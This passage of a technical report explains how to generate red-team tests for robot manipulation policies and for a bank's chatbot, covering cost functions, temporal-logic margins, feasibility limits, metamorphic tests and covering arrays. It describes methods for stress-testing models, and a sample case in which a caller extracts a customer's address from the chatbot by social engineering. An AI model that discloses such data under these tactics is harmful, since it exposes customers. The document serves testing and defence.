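# Generating Red-Team Tests for Robots and Language Models: Matching the Method to the Domain and the Input Type

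## What a red-team test is and what can vary in it

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system, or placing it in awkward situations, to find its faults before they do damage. The name comes from war games in which a "red team" played the enemy of a "blue team". Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, trace its formal use by the US military to the 1960s, when the red side stood in for the Soviet Union. According to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, computer security adopted the term for exercises in which skilled hackers test a network's defences, and AI testers borrowed it from there.

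The borrowed term "red teaming" has no settled meaning in AI. The US standards institute NIST, in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, defines it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", often in collaboration with the developers. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reserves the term for evaluation by a third party. A company that tests its own chatbot is therefore red teaming by NIST's definition but not by CISA's. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 104 research papers and found no agreed definition. In April 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC began work on a specification that covers the terminology.

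A narrower definition is more useful for making tests. A red-team test is an input or situation that someone creates to reveal that a system breaks a constraint it should keep. The constraint has to be defined first, because without one there is no basis for calling a strange output a failure. CSET points out that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does.

### The parts of a test

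A robot arm at a kitchen counter receives the instruction "put the cup in the sink" while a knife lies beside the sink and a person dries plates within reach. The arm is controlled by a *vision-language-action model*, a robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Here the policy is the *system under test*, but a tester could instead choose the complete product, including the arm, the cameras and an emergency stop. The choice affects the result because a good emergency stop can hide faults in the policy. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on experience at Microsoft, favours testing the whole application. It argues that tests of the model alone may find faults that never appear in the product, and will probably miss others because they leave out the surrounding software.

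A *constraint* is a condition that the system must keep, such as holding the gripper at least 20 centimetres from the person or never touching the knife. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) separates safety properties, which rule out a bad event, from liveness properties, which require a good event to happen eventually. The constraints above are safety properties, while "get the cup into the sink" is a liveness property. One recorded run can refute a safety property, but no finite recording can refute a liveness property, because the arm might still deliver the cup after the recording ends. A tester who cares about delivery therefore has to add a time limit.

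A *test case* is one concrete input or starting situation, such as the cup eight centimetres nearer the knife with its handle wet. A *test generator* is the person, program or model that produces test cases. A *rollout* is one complete run of the system from the test case to its outcome, and the *judge* decides whether the rollout broke the constraint. In the kitchen, the judge could be a few lines of code that read distances from a simulator, or a person watching a video recording. Software testers call the judge a *test oracle*, and *MANGO* (2026) uses the same term in describing how to generate judges automatically for robot policies.

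Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine these parts in *RedVLA*, which formally defines red teaming for robot policies as a search over starting scenes and instructions for the combination that produces the most violation on average while keeping the robot's task feasible. In their experiments, they leave the instruction unchanged and add one risky object to the scene near the arm's usual path, much like the knife by the sink. Because results vary by chance, they run each scene ten times. Across six policies in simulation, the average share of runs with the intended violation ranged from 64.9% to 95.5%.

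The *operational envelope* is the set of conditions under which the system keeps a given constraint to a stated standard. For example, the arm might keep the required distance from the person in 999 out of 1,000 rollouts when the cup is within 30 centimetres of its usual place, the handle is dry and the test takes place in daylight. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) uses a closely related concept, the "safe operating region", which is a set of starting states and later disturbances in which a policy satisfies its safety constraints. Each constraint has its own envelope, because in dim light the same arm may stay well clear of the person but still clip the knife.

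### Numbers, images and text

If a test case specifies the cup's position on the counter (two numbers), the friction between cup and gripper, and the strength of a push on the elbow joint halfway through the movement, it is a *vector*, a list of four numbers. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 25 numbers, for the positions of objects, camera and light and for some colours. A tester can limit each number to a range, for example to exclude a friction that no cup has. A program can also measure the distance between two vectors, so it can take a case that nearly failed and try another close to it. Zhao and colleagues also use distance to repair scenes that contradict the instruction. If the bowl "next to the plate" is far from it, their program makes the smallest change to the vector that puts the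 two side by side. Distances need sensible units, since a step of 0.1 is ten centimetres for a position in metres and something quite different for friction.

The kitchen can also vary as an *image*, with dimmer light or a red sponge added to the picture. A computer stores a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels as about 150,000 numbers, but the distance between two images' numbers is a poor measure of how much the scenes differ. Shifting the whole picture by one pixel changes many of the numbers but nothing important in the scene, while changing one small patch can remove the knife. Images may still offer gradients, which a tester with access to the policy's internals can use to compute how a slight change to each pixel would alter the policy's output. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that most commercial systems do not give such access, and that simple techniques often work just as well.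 With or without gradients, the picture has to look like something a camera could record, so the added sponge needs a shadow and has to rest on the counter.

A *text* test case changes the wording of the instruction, for example to "place the mug in the basin". *Libra-VLA* (2026) gives replacing "pick up" with "grasp" as a typical change that preserves meaning. Text is discrete, so a search cannot move gradually from "pick up" to "grasp" through sentences in between. CSET suggests comparing prompts by edit distance, which measures the difference between two sequences of characters or words. Edit distance is a fair measure of how much the wording has changed, but a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed, because replacing "cup" with "knife" changes the whole task but only one word.

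The input type describes what the generator produces, which may differ from what the robot receives. For example, a generator can move a simulated camera by changing a few numbers, and the policy then receives a different image. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) instead sorts changes by their effect: visual if the picture changes, semantic if the instruction changes, and behavioural if the robot has to move differently. One change can belong to several groups, as when moving a cup changes both the picture and the correct movement. Making the cup heavier changes only the movement. Because a camera can't show that difference, a tester who generates only images will never find the fault that a heavy or slippery cup would expose.

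*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied all three input types on one simulated arm. The benchmark has 10,030 altered tasks, according to *DIVA* (2026). OpenVLA-OFT, one of the policies tested, completed 97.1% of the original tasks, 85.8% with altered lighting, 81.5% with rewritten instructions, 59.7% when the camera moved, and 37.2% when the arm started in a different pose. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that a newer policy completed 96.2% of tasks with changed starting poses, but only 60.9% with changed camera views and 58.4% with rearranged objects. All of these figures count completed tasks, so an arm that drops the cup fails even if it respected every constraint about the person and the knife.

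The good score on rewritten instructions was misleading, because the wording had hardly influenced the robot's movements. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction altogether, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the arm still tended to go for the soup. A tester who varies text on a robot therefore needs some cases in which the correct behaviour changes with the words. Otherwise, a pass may mean only that the text had no effect.

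### A second example: the bank's chatbot

Another example is a language model that answers a bank's customers and must not disclose account data to anyone who has not proved their identity. A test case is one or more messages, and a rollout is the whole conversation, including anything the system looks up in the bank's records. Nearly everything that varies is text, although a customer might also attach a photograph. The user may be a fraudster or an ordinary customer with a clumsy question, and Bullwinkel and colleagues count tests that imitate either as red teaming. They also note that the same model carries far more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps with creative writing.

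A rollout takes much more work with a kitchen robot than with a language model. Gao and colleagues needed more than 1,600 trials on real robots for two case studies. Simulated trials are faster, but building an accurate simulator for a camera-guided policy in a new environment can take months, according to *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025). Conversations are quicker to run, even when people type the prompts. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, crowdworkers spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and one exercise produced a public collection of 38,961 attacks.

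The harm from a failed test also differs. A real robot arm holding a knife can permanently injure someone, which is a strong reason to search in simulation first. The bank can test on a copy of its database filled with invented customers, so a disclosure hurts nobody. After deployment, the balances are real and a disclosure can't be undone.

Violations are usually easier for a judge to recognise in the robot's test than in the chatbot's. Zhang and colleagues write their constraints as yes-or-no conditions on the state of the scene and the robot's action. Some violations happen in a single moment, such as a gripper coming too close to the person. Others build up, like repeated knocks against a glass, or require two events in order, such as picking up the knife and then swinging towards the person. For the chatbot, a program can search the replies for an invented account number, but it will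 miss a reply that merely confirms that a certain person banks there. Feffer and colleagues list the disclosure of private information among the risks that people agree on, unlike hate speech, whose definition varies. But people who agree that disclosure is wrong may still disagree about whether a particular hint counts as disclosure.

### Three aims of testing

Corso and colleagues distinguish three things that a tester may want: any failure at all, the most likely failure, or the probability of failure. The first is *falsification*, the search for any one test case that breaks the constraint. The other two need a *nominal distribution*, the probabilities with which conditions are expected to occur in use. Suppose that only two things vary in the kitchen, with these invented frequencies:

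| Cup | Handle | Share of days | Distance to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left of the sink | Dry | 90% | Kept |
| Left of the sink | Wet | 7% | Kept |
| Right, by the knife | Dry | 2.5% | Broken |
| Right, by the knife | Wet | 0.5% | Broken |

Falsification ends when the tester finds either of the failing cases. The most likely failure is the dry cup by the knife. The probability of failure is the sum of the failing cases' probabilities, 3%. The tester gets the *failure distribution* by keeping only those cases and rescaling their probabilities to add up to one. In this distribution, the dry cup accounts for five failures in six.

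The share of generated tests that make a system fail measures how well the generator finds failures, not how often the system would fail in ordinary use. In *VLAMotor* (2026), for example, 1,108 of 1,200 generated test cases (92.33%) made a robot policy fail, but the generator was searching for failures. The same caution applies to the *attack success rate* common in work on language models, which is the share of test cases or attempts that produce a violation. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) adds that this rate may not be reproducible from one session to the next, and that a banking chatbot needs to be tested with questions about banking for its score to mean much.

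For the chatbot, the aim of the test depends on who is sending the messages. The bank can use its logs to estimate what ordinary customers ask, and therefore how often they would trigger a disclosure. Fraudsters choose their messages to succeed and change them when they stop working, so past frequencies are a weak guide to future ones, and falsification is the more sensible aim for them.

### Where test cases come from

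People, programs and trained models can all generate tests. A tester can write cases by hand or set rules for them. A program can list every combination of settings or draw some at random. Guided search uses the results of earlier rollouts to choose the next test case. Generative models trained on many examples produce new images or sentences. Testers often combine these methods, and *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning* (2025) proposes teams in which people and robots work together to challenge the assumptions behind a shared task.

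This report uses "brute force" in its usual computing sense, for a program that enumerates cases. *EAST* (2026) describes one for robots that goes through every eligible combination of task, safety category and type of fault, generates settings for each, and discards those that are invalid or make no sense in context. It then removes duplicates and selects a varied subset to run. Feffer and colleagues instead use "brute-force" for manual testing by teams of people, and "brute-force + AI" for similar work in which models help, typically by writing test cases or finding errors. Together these labels cover 62 of their 104 papers.

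## Turning a constraint into a score and setting the limits of a fair test

A judge that returns only pass or fail can recognise a failure but gives a search little help in finding one. Suppose the kitchen arm comes too close to the cup in one test case out of 10,000. A program that draws cases at random will need 10,000 rollouts on average to find the first failure, and the passes before it don't show which cases were closest to failing. If the judge also returns how close the gripper came to the cup, the program can take a case where the gripper came within 6 centimetres, move the cup slightly and check whether the distance shrinks.

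For this reason, Corso and colleagues recommend a *cost function*, which scores the safety of each rollout to steer the search towards less safe cases. For collisions, a common choice is the distance at closest approach.

Repeated runs can also turn pass or fail into a graded score. In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) bend and stretch the shapes of objects until a robot policy can no longer handle them. They try each shape from many random positions and use the success rate as the score. A shape that the policy grasps in 40 of 64 tries is more promising than one it grasps in 60. Each score requires dozens of rollouts, and it doesn't help in choosing between two shapes that the policy always grasps.

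### The margin

The *margin* measures how far a rollout stayed within the constraint (positive) or went past it (negative). For the constraint "the gripper stays at least 5 cm from the cup", the tester subtracts 5 cm from every recorded distance and uses the smallest result as the margin.

| Distances (cm) | Distances minus 5 | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 8, 6, 9 | 7, 3, 1, 4 | +1 cm |
| 12, 7, 3, 9 | 7, 2, −2, 4 | −2 cm |

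The smallest result determines the score because the gripper breaks the constraint if it gets too close even once.

This calculation comes from *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for constraints on quantities that change over time. Its formulas start from simple inequalities and add words about time. "Always" means that a condition holds throughout a period, and "eventually" that it holds at some moment in the period. "Until" means that one condition holds until another becomes true. Specialists call the margin *robustness*, and Corso and colleagues cite Donzé and Maler's *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (2010) among the sources for computing it. The basic rules are short:

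- For "at least", subtract the threshold from the value. For "at most", subtract the value from the threshold.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller margin, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the minimum over time, and "eventually" takes the maximum.

The rules for time follow from those for "and" and "or". *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) explains that "always" is a long "and" over time, and "eventually" is a long "or". If the constraint were "the gripper eventually comes within 7 cm of the cup", the first row of distances would give −5, −1, +1 and −2, and the margin would be the largest of these, +1 cm.

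An "until" constraint needs both operations. One example is "the cup stays at least 10 cm above the counter until it is at least 5 cm inside the edge of the sink". In the following rollout, a negative distance means that the cup has not yet reached the sink.

| Moment | Height above the counter | Distance inside the edge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 cm | −20 cm |
| 2 | 13 cm | −8 cm |
| 3 | 12 cm | 6 cm |
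| 4 | 2 cm | 6 cm |

Under the rule in *Logic-based Resilience Computation of Power Systems Against Frequency Requirements* (2025), the tester tries each moment as the end of the wait. At moment 3, the cup is 1 cm further inside the sink than it has to be, and its lowest height before then was 3 cm above the limit. The value for moment 3 is the smaller of these two margins, +1 cm. The same calculation gives −25 cm at moment 1, −13 cm at moment 2 and +1 cm at moment 4. The margin of the whole rollout is the largest of the four values, +1 cm. The low height at moment 4 does not reduce this margin because the cup is already over the sink.

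In an aviation example from Corso and colleagues, two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. Each distance minus its minimum gives a margin. Either separation is enough, so the overall margin at each moment is the larger of the two. At 300 feet horizontally and 150 feet vertically, the margins are −200 and +50, and the pair is safe by 50 feet. If the vertical distance falls to 90 feet, the overall margin becomes −10 and the constraint is violated.

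*Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states that a positive margin guarantees the rollout kept the constraint and a negative margin guarantees the rollout broke it. A margin of exactly zero guarantees neither, so the tester has to decide in advance whether a gripper at exactly 5 cm passes.

The margin also ignores how long the arm stays near the cup. An arm that passes the cup once at 6 cm scores +1, and so does an arm that hovers at 6 cm for the whole rollout. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* therefore proposes an alternative score based on averages. A plain average of the distances would wrongly pass the failed rollout in the first table, whose average distance is 7.75 cm, well above the limit.

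Units cause another problem because, as Corso and colleagues warn, quantities with large values can dominate the result. If a tester measures distance in metres and force in newtons, a gripper that comes 2 cm too close has a margin of −0.02, and one that presses 30 newtons too hard has a margin of −30. When both happen in one rollout, the combined margin reflects only the force. Dividing each quantity by its usual range helps if the tester knows that range.

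The recording must also be frequent enough to catch brief touches. In the simulator that Zhang and colleagues used for RedVLA, the robot receives commands 20 times a second. At one metre per second, a gripper moves 5 cm between commands, so a judge that takes readings only at each command could miss a touch.

### Three types of cost in RedVLA

Zhang and colleagues write each yes-or-no condition as φ(s, a), which is 1 if a given event happens when the scene is in state s and the robot takes action a, and 0 otherwise. They build three types of cost from these events. In the table, t is a moment in the rollout and η is a limit the tester chooses.

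| Type | Formula | Household example |
|---|---|---|
| State-level | cost at t = φ(sₜ, aₜ) | The gripper picks up a kitchen knife |
| Cumulative | cost = 1 if the sum of φ(sₜ, aₜ) over the rollout is greater than η, otherwise 0 | The arm keeps knocking a bowl, with η = 3 |
| Conditional | cost = 1 if φ₁ = 1 at some moment t₁ and φ₂ = 1 at a later moment t₂, otherwise 0 | The arm turns on the stove, and a book is then on it |

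These costs record violations well but guide a search poorly. With η = 3, a rollout with three knocks has zero cost, like a rollout with none, even though one more knock would be a violation. Subtracting the number of knocks from η would give a graded score. Zhang and colleagues instead guide the search by moving the risky object towards the path that the arm took in the last rollout.

The type of constraint can determine whether the same event counts as a violation. Zhang and colleagues list "a book is on the stove" as a state-level violation, which counts even if the stove is cold. Their conditional version counts only if the arm has turned the stove on. A tester concerned about fire would choose the conditional version, while one who wants the robot to keep paper off stoves altogether would choose the state-level one.

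Even a yes-or-no event usually depends on measurements. To tell a deliberate grasp from an accidental snag, Zhang and colleagues' most elaborate grasp check requires contact with both fingers and a height of more than 6 cm, among other conditions. Pushing a knife sideways across the table counts as a separate event. For excessive force, the default threshold is 100 newtons. People chose these thresholds, and different choices would change the count of violations.

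### From a written policy to a score

No instrument measures how far a chatbot's reply is from breaking a rule. The bank's rule about account data is written as a sentence, so someone has to turn it into criteria a judge can apply. Google's *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI*, a guide for developers, starts with a written policy on what the product must not do. Testers identify failure modes from the policy, collect the model's replies to difficult prompts and label each reply by the kind of failure and harm.

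A *rubric* breaks the policy into questions and assigns points to the answers. The bank's rubric might give 3 points to a reply that states a balance, 2 to one that reveals an address and 1 to one that confirms that a named person is a customer. The judge must then combine the points. If it adds them up, confirming three customers counts as much as stating one balance. If it keeps only the worst item, as the margin does, a reply that confirms ten customers gets the same score as a reply that confirms one.

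A *classifier* is a model that assigns text to categories, here "violation" or "no violation". Its score usually estimates how likely a reply is to be a violation, and is a poor guide to how serious the violation is. A reply that scores 0.9 may be a clear but trivial disclosure, while one that scores 0.6 may be subtle and serious. A search for higher scores can therefore drift towards obvious violations. Google warns that classifiers may be inaccurate for loosely defined categories such as hate speech, and advises people to check uncertain scores. People may also label the same reply differently because of their background or beliefs, so Google suggests giving them written guidelines.

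The bank can avoid some of this uncertainty by checking *tool calls*, the structured requests that a chatbot sends to other programs, for example to look up a balance. A few lines of code can check the log to confirm that a successful identity check came before every lookup. The tester should write the rule in that form rather than as "no lookup until the customer proves their identity", because the standard definition of "until" also requires the second condition to come true at some point. Under the "until" version, a conversation in which a fraudster never proves their identity and learns nothing would count as a violation. Checking the log is exact, but it misses an address that the model repeats from earlier in the conversation, and it flags a lookup even if the reply reveals nothing.

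"Do not give dangerous advice" is much harder to score. Suppose a customer asks the bank's chatbot how to raise her transfer limit, and says the bank's fraud department has phoned and told her to move her savings to a new account. Correct instructions would be harmless to most customers but ruinous to her. A judge that reads only the reply cannot detect the danger. Even with the whole conversation, it has to weigh how likely and how bad the harm would be, and whether the lack of a warning counts as advice. A single score doesn't show how the judge settled these questions. A score based only on this rule also favours a chatbot that helps nobody because it refuses every request.

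*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) puts harmful advice in the same category as advice that goes beyond the feature's declared purpose. The second is easier to check because the judge can compare the reply with a written description, but it is a different constraint. For example, telling a customer with chest pain to call an ambulance is harmless but beyond the purpose of a bank's chatbot, while instructions for raising the transfer limit are within that purpose even when they could be harmful.

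### What makes a test feasible

A *feasible test* is a test case that could occur in use and that a sound system could pass. A test in which a robot must pick up a cup glued to the counter is not feasible, because any robot would fail it. Three research groups have written versions of this definition as formulas, and each version leaves a different part of it unchecked.

Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, look for instructions that a robot fails to carry out. They choose instructions c₁ to c_N from a *feasible set* so as to make the following quantity as small as possible, where R is the robot's success on an instruction and Div measures how varied the instructions are:

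R(c₁) + … + R(c_N) − Div(c₁, …, c_N)

An instruction belongs to the feasible set if the robot can carry it out in the current scene and has been trained for the task it describes. For example, "Push the table" requires a table in the scene. In practice, Karnik and colleagues give a vision-language model a picture of the scene and a short name for the task, and ask it for difficult ways to phrase that task. Their algorithm does not check the results. For a task that required turning a block, one of the instructions was "Rotate the position of the red block toward the right." A robot that slid the block to the right would fail the test, even though that is a reasonable reading of the sentence.

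For shapes, Goel and colleagues require the changed object to be in a set G(M) of physically plausible variants of the original object M. They move some points on the original's surface, hold others in place and let a solver bend the rest smoothly. The user can also limit the average distance the chosen points move. If three points move by 2, 4 and 6 mm, the average is 4 mm, so under a 2 mm limit the program halves all three movements. Because the limit applies only to the average, one point could still move 6 mm if the other two didn't move.

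A plausible shape may still be impossible to handle, as when a plug looks normal but is too wide for its socket. Membership of G(M) does not rule this out, but retraining results do for some shapes. One policy inserted an altered plug in 25% of attempts before retraining and 87.8% afterward, so the task was possible.

Zhang and colleagues include the task in the formula by accepting a scene only if the policy under test has an expected task reward of at least δ, the minimum for success. Read literally, this condition is too strict, because it excludes scenes in which the policy fails the task but a better one would succeed. It is also too loose, because it admits scenes in which the task can't be finished without breaking the constraint.

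Their practical check comes closer to the definition of a feasible test. Annotators confirm that a collision-free path exists in principle, and a scene enters the collection only if they and a reviewer all agree. The measured results do not meet the formula's requirement. In one group of scenes, all six policies had a task success rate of 0%, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the risky object drawing the robot away from its task. They also describe a scene in which a book replaces the moka pot that the robot should put on a lit stove. They judged it feasible because the robot could avoid the book or turn off the stove. Turning off the stove would prevent a fire but would not carry out the instruction.

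A robot can satisfy almost any safety constraint by standing still, and a chatbot can keep a secret by refusing to answer. If a test scores only the prohibition, nearly every case can be passed, and a system that does nothing scores best. Requiring the task to be achievable keeps the test fair to systems that do something useful. The bank should therefore add test cases in which a customer has proved her identity and should be told her balance.

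### Declared conditions and measured conditions

The maker of a system may also set limits by stating its *operational design domain*, the set of conditions the maker says the system is built for. The term comes from automated driving, where a company might declare that its system is for motorways in dry weather. Unlike the operational envelope, which is found by testing and applies to a single constraint, the domain covers the whole product and can be written down before anyone runs a test.

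Suppose the kitchen arm's maker says it is suitable for rooms brighter than 200 lux, a unit of light level. Tests show that the arm keeps its distance from people above 100 lux but starts to hit the knife below 300 lux. Between 200 and 300 lux, the arm breaks a constraint in conditions its maker has promised to cover, so the maker has to repair the policy or narrow the promise. Between 100 and 200 lux, the arm still keeps its distance from people, but the maker has made no claim about that range.

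The nearest equivalent for a language model is the declared purpose of a feature, which Zhou calls its functional scope. In his example, an assistant in clinical research software should answer questions about the software and its documentation, but a user asks it for a diagnosis. The question is outside the scope but is still a fair test, because users will ask such things and a sound system can refuse or direct them elsewhere. Likewise, a tester can fairly test whether the arm in a dark kitchen stops safely, but should not count the undelivered cup as a failure.

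### Limits that are too loose or too tight

If the limits are loose, a search finds impossible tests, because these are the easiest way to make a system fail. Goel and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried an extra processing step based on a model trained on pictures. On a USB plug, the step distorted the connector head more than 60 times as much as their simpler method did, even though they had marked the head as fixed. Failure to insert such a plug doesn't show a fault in the robot, and they left the step out of their experiments. The risks in RedVLA include target objects that move step by step out of the robot's reach. These scenes can fairly test whether the arm stops before it damages itself, but they are hard to reconcile with the requirement that the task stay achievable.

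Tight limits have the opposite effect. When Goel and colleagues added their movement budget, the largest drop in success the search found shrank from 76.3% to 58.3% for grasping and from 98.9% to 44.7% for opening drawers. A tester who searched only within the budget would have thought the drawer policy much sturdier than it was on the wider set of shapes. These figures don't show which limit is right, because some of the failures that the budget excluded may involve handles that nobody would make. Measuring a few dozen real drawer handles would be a better way to choose the limit than searching further.

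Corso and colleagues describe a softer limit, which penalises unlikely conditions instead of excluding them. The search minimises c(x) − λp(x), where c(x) is the cost of condition x, for example the margin, p(x) is its likelihood, and λ is a weight that the tester picks. Suppose that one condition has a margin of −2 and a likelihood of 0.01, and another has a margin of −1 and a likelihood of 0.2. With λ = 10, they score −2.1 and −3, so the search selects the milder and more likely failure. With λ = 1, they score −2.01 and −1.2, so it selects the rarer one. The tester therefore has to justify the choice of λ, just as they would have to justify a sharp boundary.

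Limits can also exclude whole kinds of failure. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed lists of risky objects and violations restrict the dangers they can find. Their search also adds only one object and moves it only horizontally. If the arm fails only when a wet handle and a knife are both present, moving the knife across the counter will not reveal the failure.

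## Hand-written tests, exhaustive programs and random sampling

The simplest way to produce test cases is to ask people who know the work what could go wrong and write down their answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from a possible harm and working backwards to how someone might cause it, because this is more likely to find real risks than starting from attack techniques. They also leave out attacks that rely on abilities the system lacks. For example, a small model that can't decode a scrambled message won't follow instructions hidden in one.

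### From an incident or a rule to test cases

Suppose a user told the bank's chatbot that she was a customer's wife, gave his date of birth, asked where his new card would be sent, and learned his address. The team records the harm, the constraint that the chatbot broke, and the circumstances that may have contributed to the failure: the claimed marriage, the correct date of birth and the indirect question. The team writes a test case for each of the seven ways these can occur, alone or together. It adds an eighth in which the customer has proved his identity and the chatbot should give him the address.

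A tester can also derive several test cases from a written rule. If the gripper must stay at least 20 centimetres from the person, the tester can place the person's hand so that the arm's usual path would pass it at 25, 20 and 15 centimetres, then repeat each case with the hand moving.

*Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026) describes a tool that helps people collect such cases. When a user marks a chatbot's reply as wrong and gives a reason, the tool generates a few similar cases for the user to label. All of them go into a test set that the user reruns after changing the chatbot's instructions. In a study with 16 people, participants built larger and richer test sets with this tool than with a simpler one.

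One run per test case is rarely enough for a generative model. To check an image generator for gender bias, Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote prompts that mentioned people such as a secretary and a boss without specifying their gender. They ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the genders in the pictures by hand.

*Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning* describes a more systematic way to build a hazard list. A program takes a simple model of the task, made up of states and actions. For each state, it lists every action the robot could take and the state that would follow, such as "cup on the counter, grasp, cup in the gripper". With 20 states, 10 possible actions in each and one result per action, the list has 200 entries. The program then lists the assumptions behind each action, for example that the gripper is empty before a grasp. Finally, a chatbot asks the team prepared questions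 to help them find what the model leaves out, and the team revises the model and repeats the process.

In the experiments, ChatGPT proposed the revisions and one of the researchers narrowed them down. A planning program then used the revised models to solve 350 of 400 tasks that included randomly chosen failures. In the Mars science mission, the suggestions began to repeat around the sixth round. The team may have run out of ideas by then, with some hazards still missing from the list. In 12 trials on real robots, there were two failures, both because a colour detector missed a hazard under certain lighting. A list of states and actions could easily leave out that kind of failure.

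Larger groups can write more tests. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 crowdworkers tried to make Anthropic's language models say harmful things. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and chose the more harmful one, so each turn gave two chances to find a violation. The workers produced the 38,961 attacks mentioned earlier, but roughly 50 people wrote about 80% of them. Some workers reused one sentence with different words filled in, which let them finish more paid tasks.

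The workers also rated their own success. When reviewers rated 1,000 of the conversations again, agreement was only 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.49 when Ganguli and colleagues reduced the five-point ratings to success or failure. The count of successful attacks therefore depended heavily on who judged them.

According to Feffer and colleagues, crowdworkers with little time also tend to stick to harms that are easy to produce, while subject experts explore risks in more detail. For the bank, a few fraud investigators with several days each would probably be more useful than a large crowd with half an hour each. Hand-written tests are enough when the bank needs only one convincing failure, or when the constraint is narrow and past incidents cover most ways of breaking it.

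### Templates and metamorphic tests

A *template* is a test case with gaps that a program fills in. The template "Has NAME paid the TYPE bill yet?" produces 400 messages from 50 names and 8 types of bill. If the chatbot treats all names and bills alike, those 400 messages test little more than one message would. Templates are most useful when the filled-in words might change the chatbot's response, for example when a foreign name might confuse the identity check.

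A *metamorphic test* changes something that should not matter and checks that the behaviour stays the same. The tester doesn't need to know the ideal behaviour, only that two rollouts should match.

| Input | Change | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Move the arm, counter, cup and person one metre to the left in the simulator | The margin, apart from small rounding errors |
| Image | Darken the camera picture slightly | The arm's path around the person |
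| Text | Replace "What's Ms Okafor's balance?" with "What is Ms Okafor's balance?" | The refusal to answer without proof of identity |

Two matching rollouts can both be wrong. An arm that hits the person in both normal and dim light passes the image test, so the judge still has to check the constraint in each rollout. A policy that ignores its instructions, like the one that kept going for the alphabet soup, also passes every test that only rewords the instruction.

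*TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) turns metamorphic tests into a score. It applies the same change to a set of labelled inputs and counts how many the model still classifies correctly. The changes include darkening and blurring pictures of traffic signs, and adding typing errors to questions. A strong enough change can make the correct answer impossible to recognise. The researchers tried to detect this with an automatic measure of image realism, but pictures with the same realism score could be recognisable or unrecognisable. A person should therefore look at a sample of the changed pictures before counting failures.

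### Grids and covering arrays

A *grid* contains every combination of chosen settings. Suppose a tester varies six factors in the kitchen: cup position, friction, light, camera angle, the person's position and the strength of a push. With five levels each, the grid has 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. Running them all at two minutes each takes about 521 hours, or nearly 22 days. A seventh factor with five levels would raise that to 2,604 hours. A full grid is practical when there are few factors and levels, as in the first section's cup and handle example, which had four combinations.

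An *orthogonal array* is a much shorter list in which every pair of levels, for any two factors, appears equally often. For six factors at five levels, 25 runs are enough. To build the list, the tester numbers the levels from 0 to 4 and goes through all 25 choices of a level *i* for the first factor and a level *j* for the second. The other four levels are the remainders after dividing *i* + *j*, *i* + 2*j*, *i* + 3*j* and *i* + 4*j* by 5. Three of the 25 runs look like this:

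| Cup position (*i*) | Friction (*j*) | Light (*i* + *j*) | Camera (*i* + 2*j*) | Person (*i* + 3*j*) | Push (*i* + 4*j*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The whole list takes 50 minutes. If the arm fails whenever the friction is at level 2 and the light at level 3, the test in the second row of the table will reveal the failure. But the list will miss a failure that occurs only when cup position 0 and friction 0 coincide with light level 3, because those first two settings occur together only in the first row, where the light is at level 0. The 25 runs contain only a fifth of the 125 combinations of levels for any three factors.

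A longer list can include every triple. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) defines a *covering array* as the smallest set of test cases that contains every combination of any *t* factors. For six factors at five levels, the sizes are as follows:

| Combinations included | Runs | Time at two minutes a run |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 25 | 50 minutes |
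| Every triple | 125 | 4 hours 10 minutes |
| Every group of four | 625 | 20 hours 50 minutes |
| Every group of five | 3,125 | 104 hours |
| All six (the full grid) | 15,625 | 521 hours |

Many other mixes of factors and levels need more runs than this pattern suggests. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) points out that testers first have to reduce continuous quantities to a few levels. If the tester places the cup at 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 centimetres, even the full grid will miss a failure that occurs only between 13 and 17 centimetres.

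The number of possible tests grows in the same way for language models. Amazon's technical report on its Nova models (2025) describes more than 300 red-teaming techniques, which its testers tried individually and in combination. Even 300 techniques make 44,850 pairs, and each pair can be tried on different topics and in different languages.

### How many factors a fault involves

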